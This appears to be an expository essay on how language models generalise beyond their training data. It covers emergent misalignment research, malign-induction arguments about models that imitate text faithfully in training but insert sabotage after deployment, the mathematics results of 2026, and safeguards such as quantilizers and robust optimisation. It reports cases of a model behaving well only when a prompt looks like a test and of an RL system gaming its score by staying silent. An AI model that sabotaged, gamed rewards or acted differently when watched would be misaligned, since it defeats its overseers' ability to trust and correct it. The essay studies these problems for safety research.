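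On this account, GPT-4o learned during pretraining to write as many kinds of character, including villains. Strengthening a villain lowers the loss by making bad advice about cars more probable, but it also changes the answers to everything else. A network that gave bad advice only about cars would need the villain plus a condition that suppresses it on other topics, so the narrow behaviour is the more complicated change. The same reasoning covers the old bird names, which a nineteenth-century character would use, and the teaching material, which an honest character would provide.

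Several experiments support the account. Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, whose scores carry far less information than written examples. This suggests that the scores select something already present in the model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text related to persona features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried various training schedules to find a narrower solution, but none clearly improved behaviour on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), a study by Soligo and colleagues also showed that the broad solution is the easier one.

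Nadaf tested whether the change depends on structure the model already had before fine-tuning. He compared the model's activations under system prompts that described the speaker as reckless or careful, and found a few directions that separated the two across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn to give that advice without becoming misaligned more broadly. Nadaf also tested only one model.

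Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the model switches to an evil persona. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 prompts were from the fine-tuning data. The further a prompt was from the data, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. When a system prompt made a model play an evil character, its answers did not become less malicious with distance. Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into program code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

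This is good evidence against an all-or-nothing switch, but weaker evidence against the idea that fine-tuning strengthens existing characters, because it could strengthen them more on some prompts than on others. Distance also describes where the effect is strong, but doesn't explain why training on insecure code should produce praise for dictators rather than merely careless answers.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity that any explanation will have to account for. They fine-tuned five models on bad advice about one subject and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers about that subject and about others. They converted each rate to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. On this scale, the results for each pair of subjects fell close to a single straight line across all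 five models and many training settings. As a hypothetical example, if the line had a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −1, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe home-repair advice 16% of the time, and a model that gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe home-repair advice 31% of the time.

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay moved a model along its line but hardly changed the line. These settings therefore reduced the side effect mainly by weakening the trained behaviour. Changing which layers could learn had more effect. The slope from medical advice to home repairs was 0.63 when only the first three layers changed and 0.37 when only the last three did. One of the five models was a Mamba, so the shared line does not depend on the transformer architecture. The pattern was less exact for models left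 out of the fit. The choice of layers also made almost no difference for excessive flattery, another trait tested.

### Is choosing the bias part of choosing the goal?

Alignment researchers often divide their problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the question of whether a model that did perfectly on the training objective would behave as people want. Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a model that keeps doing well on that objective after deployment. Inductive bias is hard to place in either category, because a perfect loss on existing text does not determine how the model continues prompts outside that text.

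Finnveden (2021), in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, argues that "optimal" prediction has no meaning until someone specifies a distribution over all the prompts a model might receive. The amount of text on the internet is tiny compared with that set of prompts, so the specification has to describe a hypothetical process that would produce much more text, and Finnveden considers three such processes.

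One way to define the target distribution is to take a universal prior, like Solomonoff's, and update it on the training text. Finnveden rejects this because such a prior may favour dangerous hypotheses. A second is to ask how people would continue the text if they became extremely good at predicting it, but this may not define a target for models far beyond human ability. A third is to take all the ways that random quantum events could have made history unfold from some past moment, and keep only the histories in which researchers in 2020 trained the same network on the same text. In most of these histories, the researchers also held back some further text, and the target is the distribution of that text across all of them. Finnveden prefers this definition but admits that it is contrived.

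Other alignment researchers go further and argue that if the loss leaves the model's behaviour on unseen prompts open, choosing an inductive bias is part of specifying what the model should do, and so belongs to outer alignment. A reader's comment on *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* similarly argues that prediction is not a well-defined goal until someone also supplies a prior. Finnveden treats a dangerous bias as an inner alignment problem, because if "optimal" means predicting correctly on every input the model actually receives, a model with such a bias has failed to reach the optimum. The disagreement is largely about terminology, since both sides accept that a good training loss cannot rule out a dangerous bias.

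### Malign induction

One danger is malign induction, in which a model favours a hypothesis that predicts the training text well but fails harmfully elsewhere. For example, a model might settle on the hypothesis that all sufficiently intelligent people who write about AI safety are secretly working to build an unsafe system. It would imitate their existing articles perfectly but put sabotage into new ones. Or it might treat its text as the output of a simulation whose operators could change the rules at any time.

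One argument holds that such a hypothesis could win even though it sounds elaborate. A straightforward explanation of some observations has to describe a world and then specify where in that world the observations come from. In a universe with billions of observers, the location alone takes many bits. A competing explanation describes a different universe whose inhabitants deliberately choose to simulate this one stream of observations. Their choice singles out the stream, so the explanation may need fewer bits to locate it. If it saves 10 bits overall, it gets 1,024 times the weight, and its inhabitants can decide what the reasoner predicts next. Such a hypothesis may win more easily in a language model, because the model already has to represent people who scheme and deceive, and representing a few more adds little complexity.

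One reply is that a language model has to continue any prompt from any author. A hypothesis that saves bits by singling out one observer gains little, because it still has to produce the right text for all the others. Across all prompts, it may need as many bits as an honest hypothesis.

Another reply is that because people wrote the text, the simplest way to predict it may be to use human concepts and a human picture of the world, which would be less alien than an exact physical model with a translator attached. The researchers who make this reply also doubt it, because a picture of the world could be human in almost every respect and still include a few agents trying to break out of a simulation. A model can also predict better by knowing more than the writer. A journalist covering an earthquake has reports from the scene, but a model given only the headline has to work out what probably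 happened. The better it does this, the further it may move from a human point of view.

Finnveden argues that the hypothesis that predicts best on everything the model ever meets will be safe, because a hypothesis that uses its predictions to gain power has to make some of them wrong. For example, a model that answers every science question correctly cannot sabotage any of its answers. But nobody can check in advance which hypothesis will predict best, because a power-seeking one could predict perfectly in training and testing and become less accurate only after deployment. Finnveden adds that the problem is just as serious for systems that learn to imitate people, since imitating someone means predicting what they will do.

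Another commenter on the post notes that with unlimited data Solomonoff's method stops being malign, whatever programming language it uses. Unlimited data helps only with prompts that the source can produce. Mészáros and colleagues point out that the starting weights still determine the answer to impossible prompts after any amount of training.

Emergent misalignment shows that a network can learn a harmful rule much broader than its data require, and that the rule can stay hidden on most test prompts. It is not an example of malign induction, because the fine-tuning data in those experiments already contained bad behaviour. The theoretical argument for malign induction concerns an ideal reasoner that weighs every possible program. Transformers are far from that, as their trouble with odd and even numbers shows. A network with a fixed amount of computation per token cannot simulate a universe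 and its inhabitants. It could at most learn a compressed imitation of what those inhabitants would write, and nobody has worked out whether that would still be simpler than an honest prediction.

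## How do current models do on problems and text unlike their training data?

Most of the evidence about inductive bias comes from small networks or from models that researchers deliberately altered. The best commercial models are harder to study because nobody outside the companies can see their training data. To measure how well such a model handles unfamiliar prompts, we first need a way to tell which prompts are unfamiliar to it.

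### Measuring distance from the training data

The simplest way to find text that is not in a model's training data is to choose text written after the developer collected the data. But new text may differ very little from old text. A football report from 2026 can match one from 2016 in everything but the names and the score. The cut-off date that a developer announces may also apply only to pretraining, and later training stages may include newer text.

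Unsolved problems can avoid this difficulty because there is no solution to copy, but a list of them may include problems whose published solutions its compiler doesn't know about. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, and that the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution.

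Researchers can also compare a model's loss on different subjects, but subjects differ in entropy. A loss of 1 nat per token on contracts and 3 on poems may only mean that poems are inherently harder to predict. A fair comparison requires a second model, trained on poems, to show what loss is achievable on them. When the corpus is secret, outsiders do not know which subjects are new to the model.

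Another option is to calculate how improbable a text is under an open model, used as a stand-in for the unknown source. This works without the corpus, but it doesn't separate how strange a text is from how much detail it contains. A list of random digits is a familiar kind of text, yet each digit adds 2.3 nats to its improbability. The stand-in's probabilities are also least reliable for rare text, where they matter most.

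The most direct way to check whether test material appeared in the training data is to search the corpus for overlapping passages. This finds copies but can miss translations and paraphrases, and outsiders cannot search a secret corpus. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians working on the problem accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this. A search of the training data might help settle the dispute, but only OpenAI can run one.

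Outsiders can instead keep some test questions private. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) describes a test of 2,700 difficult public academic questions and a further private set that the company uses to check for overfitting to the public ones. If a model scored 60% on the public questions and 45% on equally hard private ones, it would probably have trained on the public ones. Equal scores would be less informative, because the training data could still contain thousands of similar questions.

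### Text from after the training period

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) compared pairs of models to measure how the dates of the training text affect predictions of newer text. For each of three collections of text, they trained two base models, each with 287 million parameters, on equal amounts of text. One model's corpus ended in September 2017, and the other's included text from 2018 and 2019. Both models then predicted the same 24,000 documents from those two years, which neither had trained on.

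| Test documents | Perplexity with recent training text | Perplexity without it | Extra loss per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.11 | 22.45 | 0.06 nats |
| News, larger collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 0.15 nats |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 0.08 nats |

The gap grew as the documents became more recent. It grew faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle articles, and fastest for names and numbers. Part of the difference between the collections arises because the second model, used for comparison, was trained on different shares of documents from the test years, about 35% in the larger news collection and 6% in the smaller one.

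Errors on new words were much larger than these averages. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words that were common in the later news but rare or absent before, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. The older model's perplexity on these words was 110, five times its average. Perplexity was 695 when such a word first appeared in a document. At the second appearance, it was 76 if the first was still within the text the model could use, and 2,719 if it was not. The model could therefore predict a new word by copying it from earlier in the document, so a prompt can supply some of the information missing from the training data.

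Larger models lost accuracy over time in the same way, and a model trained on newer text could beat one 60% larger. But all these models were thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest. The difficulty with new names should last longer, because a model can't infer from old text who will win an election, however much computation it uses. But current models may be much better at using a new name once the prompt explains it.

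### Right answers that are unlikely text

A model can also fail because the right answer is improbable, even when a simple rule determines it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this because language models learn to predict internet text, and they found the effect in tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words, and 13% of the time when it was unlikely.

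Suppose a network reads a cipher imperfectly, and the hidden message is "The mat sat on the cat". The coded letters favour this message over "The cat sat on the mat" by 100 to 1. But if the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times as common in text, combining the two kinds of evidence favours the wrong answer by 10 to 1. A program that applied the cipher's rule exactly would ignore how common each sentence is.

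*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same sensitivity to probability across a range of models and tasks. The GPT-4 figures don't show how often current models fail at ciphers, because a model that reasons step by step can decode one letter at a time and check the result. In the example, if the evidence from the letters were clearer, at 100,000 to 1, it would outweigh the ordinary sentence's higher prior probability.

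### The mathematics results of October 2026

The strongest evidence that models can go beyond existing text comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computation as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful subscription service. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

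*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions amount to about 6% of the problems the model tried. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, and most of the rest were general proofs. About 42% came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

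One of the checked results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians could previously rule out zeros only in a sliver at each edge that narrows farther along the strip. The model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip's width on each side. It needed more than the standard procedure to get this result.

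Some of the unchecked results had errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. None of the three had a Lean proof.

### Does a new proof leave the training distribution?

Nearly every long passage is new text, so it means little that a new proof is too. It matters more how the source would have continued the same prompt. People writing about a famous open problem usually say that it is open, and most who claim a proof are wrong. A model that matched the source perfectly would do the same. OpenAI's prompt worked against this tendency by telling the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open", but a correct proof is still a very unlikely continuation under the source.

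The rules of proof, however, are familiar, because a corpus contains many examples of valid steps. A long proof combines such steps in a new order. Mathematics therefore differs from birthdays, where no rule leads from known cases to new ones. The results show that a model can follow learned rules to conclusions that nobody had reached. The theorems on arbitrary facts do not cover this kind of generalisation.

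The proofs vary in whether their ideas were also new. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a trick of his own in the model's work on two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with another from a different field. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on the Riemann hypothesis proves a new theorem but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The essay *The Infinite Monkeys Aren’t Random Anymore* argues that some open problems can be solved by combining known pieces that nobody had put together before.

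Recombining material from the training data can still produce something very different from anything in it. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. According to Physics World, another proof from that period took a new route and filled less than a page, whereas earlier AI solutions to Erdős's problems had used standard techniques.

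The October release also included a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for many years. She said the proof used a recursive construction unlike either of the standard ones, and described it as "some alien craziness". She also found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to read it. Of these examples, this is the best evidence of a new method, although her first reading may have missed a connection to earlier work.

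These models are also trained on more than human text. Mathematical answers are right or wrong, so developers can let a model attempt problems and reward it for correct answers. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* credits such training with much of the progress of the past five years. If a model has practised on millions of problems, an open problem may be close to some of them even if it is far from anything a person has written. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI said in September that a model had solved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training", but the company has not explained what that training involved.

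The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that without such details nobody can tell whether the ability extends beyond mathematics. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), he suggests that the system could depend on Lean and artificial training data, and not be general at all. The results cover most areas of mathematics, so the ability is general at least within mathematics. They provide much less evidence about subjects where no program can check the answers.

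OpenAI has also not published the problems the model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out. With the full list, researchers could test whether the model failed more often on problems with less related literature. Some of the questions are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model wrote them itself, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If so, some problems may have been chosen because they suited the model's methods.

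A low success rate matters less when a program can check the answers. Suppose each attempt at a problem has an independent 10% chance of producing a correct proof. Then 44 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one correct proof, and Lean can identify it. A user who asks once and has no checker gets a wrong answer 90% of the time and may not notice.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Yet leading models still make mistakes on questions that most people find trivial. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 such questions in 136 groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them.

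They tested 18 models and compared what each could do at its best with what it did reliably.

| Standard | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Able to succeed, given several attempts | 100% |
| Right consistently, across repeats and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But users often need consistency. A company that automates a task needs the model to succeed every time, not once in four attempts. Across all 18 models, the gap between the last two standards ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

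These figures overstate how often models fail on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues started each group from a question that at least one of five slightly older models had answered wrongly at least once in four attempts. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. Google reports in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that models made significant progress on the exam in the preceding six months.

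The exam was not designed to measure distance from the training data. Its questions were new, which rules out simple copying, but counting objects in a photograph is a familiar task. How strange a question seems to people is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will fail. Small changes to a question can affect a model's performance even when the question still requires the same skill.

Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less on visual tasks than on text. The exam also includes tasks that resemble the cipher test, such as manipulating symbols by a rule that ignores their meaning, or following an instruction that rules out the most natural answer. These and all the other non-visual tasks together account for at most 27% of the errors. This suggests that improbable answers cause the best current models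 less trouble than they caused GPT-4, although the exam and the cipher test are too different to compare directly.

### Guessing when knowledge runs out

A model can't use reasoning to work out an arbitrary fact it never learned, so it can only guess or say that it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. To calculate a model's "hallucination rate", the firm takes the questions the model didn't answer correctly and finds the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. Rates differ widely among leading models. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

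Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. One gives false answers to 59% of the remaining 400 questions, or 236, and the other to 4%, or 16. This rate has to be read together with the number of correct answers, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

Developers all train on large parts of the same web, so differences between their corpora are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The gap more likely reflects choices made in later training, such as whether to reward a model for admitting ignorance or for attempting an answer. However, Artificial Analysis compared finished products, so we cannot use its figures to separate the effects of those choices from the effects of size, reasoning effort or what each model knows. The questions that models fail to answer correctly also differ, and those that a more knowledgeable model fails may be harder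 to recognise as unknown.

### What carries over between base models and assistants

Lazaridou and colleagues tested base models. The GPT-4 results, the Humanity's First Exam results and the guessing rates all come from models that had further training. The mathematics results almost certainly do too, since the model followed instructions to solve problems. None of these tests compared a base model with its further-trained version.

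Success after further training does not show that the base model's probabilities were right. Suppose a base model writes a correct proof in one attempt out of a million, and reinforcement learning raises this to one in ten. The base model may already have had the ability to write the proof, but samples from it would almost never have included a correct one. The researchers who hoped to use a pretrained model as a research assistant wanted it to continue new prompts well without further training, and the October results do not test whether it can.

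A model's guessing rate after further training also doesn't show how well calibrated the base model was. Without instructions, a base model continues a question as the source of the text would, so its distribution over possible answers could be quite accurate even when most answers sampled from it are wrong. Further training might teach the model to decline to answer in such cases, or to state its most likely guess confidently.

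A base model's loss is also limited evidence of how an assistant will perform. Even if the base model has high perplexity on the name of a new prime minister, the assistant may search the web for the answer or say that its information is out of date. OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs began with a base model of unusually low loss, but the company also improved its later training over the same years, so we cannot tell from the losses alone how much of the progress came from pretraining.

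## What lowers the risk on unfamiliar prompts?

The simplest precaution is to avoid unfamiliar prompts, but a user needs some way to recognise them. Some alignment researchers have proposed testing whether a model with no access to the training data could tell the prompt from a new training example. If it could not, the prompt is close enough to the source of the training data that the low average loss should apply to it too.

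### Keeping prompts near the training data

We can quantify this test with a judge who reads one text, which is equally likely to be a user's prompt or a new text from the source. The best possible judge is right with probability (1 + t)/2, where t is the total variation distance between the two distributions. If that judge is right 51% of the time, t is 0.02, so a failure can be at most two percentage points more common on users' prompts than on source text. A model that fails on 0.1% of source texts then fails on at most 2.1% of prompts. Unlike the density-ratio bound, this bound remains useful when a few prompts have zero probability under the source. But a limit of 2.1% is too weak a guarantee if a single failure would be a disaster.

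The best possible judge is also hard to find. Even if a simple classifier cannot separate prompts from source text, a better one might, and the best judge available could be the language model itself. The researchers who proposed the test worry that a very capable model could infer from its training data how people would later use it, and so recognise a real prompt, but they doubt that the data contain enough information for this.

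One proposal is to do new research in small steps, so that each prompt stays close to the training data. A researcher asks the model to summarise a paper, criticise a draft or expand an outline, all of which resemble text people already write. People check the results, and developers add the good ones to the training data. The next prompt can then build on the new work and still be close to the updated training data, even if it is far from the original corpus.

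Working in small steps takes time and human effort, and some problems may require one large leap. Small biases could also add up and lead the research in a useless direction. OpenAI's model solved open problems mostly from single prompts, so a cautious user might give up a lot, although in mathematics a program can check the answer.

### Quantilizers

A mildly selective prompt resembles a quantilizer, a design for cautious AI systems by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks them by how useful they seem and picks at random from a top fraction of the distribution instead of taking the best action. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as following the base distribution, and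 choosing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

The reason is the same as for the density-ratio bound. No action can become more than 1/f times as likely as before, so for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of quantilizer ≤ (1/f) × expected cost of base distribution

If a person would cause a catastrophe once in a million attempts, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% of that person's actions would cause one at most once in 10,000. The same limit applies to drawing 100 responses from a language model and keeping the best, because this makes any response at most 100 times as likely. A prompt that matches one text in 100 also makes each matching text exactly 100 times as likely.

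The guarantee only limits risk relative to the base distribution, so that distribution must already be very safe. If one plan in 50 is catastrophic, a limit of 100 times that risk guarantees nothing. A language model's distribution may contain rare but dangerous text, such as the output of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant scientist, and strong selection for brilliance could favour it. Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The increases in probability can multiply over a series of decisions, so a program that picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a whole plan up to 10 billion times as likely.

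### When the base distribution is a learned imitation

As a related safeguard, developers of assistants already penalise models for straying from the pretrained distribution during reinforcement learning. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty may fail in new situations because the pretrained model only approximates the people it imitates.

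Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but an imitator presses it with probability 1%. This mistake adds only 0.01 nats to the imitator's loss. A system that always presses the button diverges from the imitator by 4.6 nats, which a developer might allow, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an ideal reasoner, like Solomonoff's, that imitates trusted people. Their result covers events that never occurred in the training data.

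1. Take any explanation of the people's behaviour that the reasoner considers.
2. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until the new event and then does whatever earns a near-maximal score.
3. If the event and the scoring rule are simple to describe, the variant's program is only slightly longer, say by 20 bits.
4. The two explanations fit the training data equally well, so the variant keeps at least 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of the original.

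A system that switches to seeking a high score after the event therefore diverges from the imitator by at most 20 bits (about 14 nats) over its whole future. More training data hardly help, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly as data are added.

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a system trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's side. The system scored higher when the student's replies sounded more positive, and it could diverge from Mixtral by at most 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. It learned to say nothing, after which the student said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because more silence was then easy to predict. When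 GPT-3.5 compared this teacher with one played by Mixtral alone, it preferred Mixtral's 88.7% of the time.

A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure. But the experiment shows why a small divergence per token can be misleading, since a change of behaviour can add to the divergence only once and still last for the rest of the text.

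### Widening the training data

Developers can add training data that resembles the unfamiliar prompts, rather than changing the prompts to resemble the training data. In 2026, some alignment researchers argued that assistants learn good behaviour mostly from chats and small tasks, and that developers should not rely on it carrying over to far more serious decisions. They want developers to train assistants directly on such decisions, including whether to evade human control and how an assistant should reason about its own goals. They also want the training data to vary more in details that should not affect the assistant's behaviour, such as the setting and length of a conversation.

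Varied training data has helped in robotics. In 2016, researchers trained a drone to fly using only simulated images, and varying the walls, lighting and furniture greatly improved its flight in the real world. But it is hard to know which details to vary, and nobody has a good list for language models. The range of variation matters too, since a network trained on pictures of forks with three and five prongs will probably recognise one with four but may fail on one with two. If situations differ in 100 independent ways, widening the range of each by 10% makes the volume to cover about 14,000 times larger. A network that learns a general rule does not need examples from every part of that volume, but its behaviour then depends on which rule it learns.

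Writing the new examples by hand is slow, so developers would have a model generate both the situations and the good responses. Critics object that if a program could reliably produce good responses to new situations, developers could use that program directly. If it could not, its examples might be shallow, repeating only the general points of existing human text. One answer is that a model can reason at length about each example, and a model trained on the results may then respond well without repeating all that reasoning. This saves computation but does not correct mistakes in the reasoning.

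Unusual situations also tend to look artificial, so a model trained on them may learn to behave well only when a prompt looks like a test. Some researchers suspect this happened to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Gaps in what the training data cover can have a similar result. In one case, good examples hid the effects of training on insecure code without fully removing them.

### Training for the worst case

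Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can neglect rare kinds of text. Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the average over one distribution by the worst average over a set of them:

min over θ of [ max over P in 𝒫 of E(loss of θ on x, with x drawn from P) ]

θ denotes the model's parameters, and 𝒫 is the set of distributions the developer wants to prepare for. If the deployment distribution is in 𝒫, the model's average loss on it cannot exceed the maximum over 𝒫, even if the developer does not know which member it is.

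In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), Oren, Sagawa and colleagues measured how mixing news into the training text affected a model's predictions of Yelp restaurant reviews. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Perplexity rose to 43 when the training text was 10% reviews and 90% news, but a smaller amount of news slightly improved predictions.

Their first choice of 𝒫 allowed every sufficiently large subset of the training sentences. This failed badly, with a perplexity above 80, because the worst subset can consist of garbled sentences that no user would write. They therefore sorted the sentences into ten topics and allowed only the topic proportions to change. No topic could become more than 1/α times as common as in the training data, so α limits the density ratio.

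They also had to correct for some topics being harder to predict than others. Without a correction, training concentrated on news, which has a higher entropy than reviews. They therefore subtracted a rough estimate of each topic's entropy, which they got from a bigram model.

| Topic | Share of training text | Loss above baseline | Share in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 10% | 0.6 nats | 50% |
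| Reviews | 20% | 0.4 nats | 50% |
| News | 70% | 0.3 nats | 0% |

Recipes have the highest loss, so the worst mixture gives them the largest share allowed, 50%, which is five times their original 10%. Reviews make up the other 50%. The average loss is 0.35 nats on the original mixture and 0.5 nats on the worst one. Training alternates between lowering the loss on the worst mixture and recalculating the shares.

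When reviews made up 10% of the training text, this method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from another website, which were similar to the training text but not part of it. However, it predicted common news sentences less accurately. A cautious setting of α also raised perplexity by about 2 points when the training text contained only Yelp reviews and so already matched the test text.

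Later work has used the idea to choose training data for larger models. *DoReMi* (2023) finds the kinds of text on which a model does worst compared with a reference model, and uses this to set how much of each kind goes into the pretraining corpus. The larger model still minimises its average loss on the new mixture. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning after pretraining.

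All of these methods depend on the developer's choice of groups. If the groups are topics, a model can have a low loss on every topic and still fail on a rare kind of prompt within one of them. The training data must also contain examples from each group, because reweighting cannot add missing examples.

### Choosing among models that fit equally well

If repeated training produces models with equal losses but different behaviour, a developer can train several and keep the best. However, changing the random seed may not produce enough variety. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several image classifiers together and penalised them for relying on the same features. A second penalty discouraged features that do not vary in natural images, such as single isolated pixels.

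Teney and colleagues first tested their new method on collages of four small pictures: two of digits, one of clothing and one of a vehicle. In training, any one of the four was enough to predict the label. A model trained in the ordinary way relied on a few pixels of the simplest digit and did no better than guessing when only another picture was informative. With the new method, they trained eight models and then fine-tuned them. For each picture, they report the accuracy of the model that did best when only that picture was informative. These accuracies were 99.7%, 90.9%, 81.4% and 67.4%, close to those from training on each picture alone.

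Teney and colleagues then tested their method on detecting tumours in microscope images from several hospitals. On images from a new hospital, ordinary training gave 68.4% accuracy, and the best model from their method reached 82.5%. But they could not identify that model from accuracy on images from the original hospitals. They conclude that, without further assumptions, performance on the training distribution cannot be used to identify the best model for another distribution.

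These figures come from using the correct labels for the new images to choose the best model. In practice, a small labelled sample might be enough. The models' accuracies on 1% of the new hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 99.87% with their accuracies on the rest. But the best model for one new hospital was usually not the best for another, so a developer needs labelled examples from the setting where the model will be used.

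Stress tests can supply such examples for a language model, as long as someone knows what a good response looks like. The tests have to be large enough to distinguish real differences between models from chance. If 20 equally good models each have a 50% chance of answering any of 100 questions correctly, the highest score will be about 59% on average. The developer should therefore retest the chosen model on new questions. This still won't reveal failures on prompts that nobody thought to test.

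### Voting and abstaining

A developer who has several models could also take a majority vote of their answers. Suppose each of three models is wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. If they all give the same wrong answers to the same questions, the majority is still wrong on 10%, and their agreement doesn't reveal the errors. On the collages, Teney and colleagues found that combining their models' predictions failed completely.

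Taking a majority vote over several samples from one model has a similar weakness, because voting reduces the randomness of sampling but doesn't correct the model's bias. If a model gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time, the majority of 101 samples is wrong about 98% of the time.

Real models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one. The vote may have done worse than the best model partly because it included weaker models.

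Using models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two had no publicly known connection. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so the overlap may grow as models improve. Shared training text and similar designs could explain much of this overlap, as they could for the errors common to all reruns.

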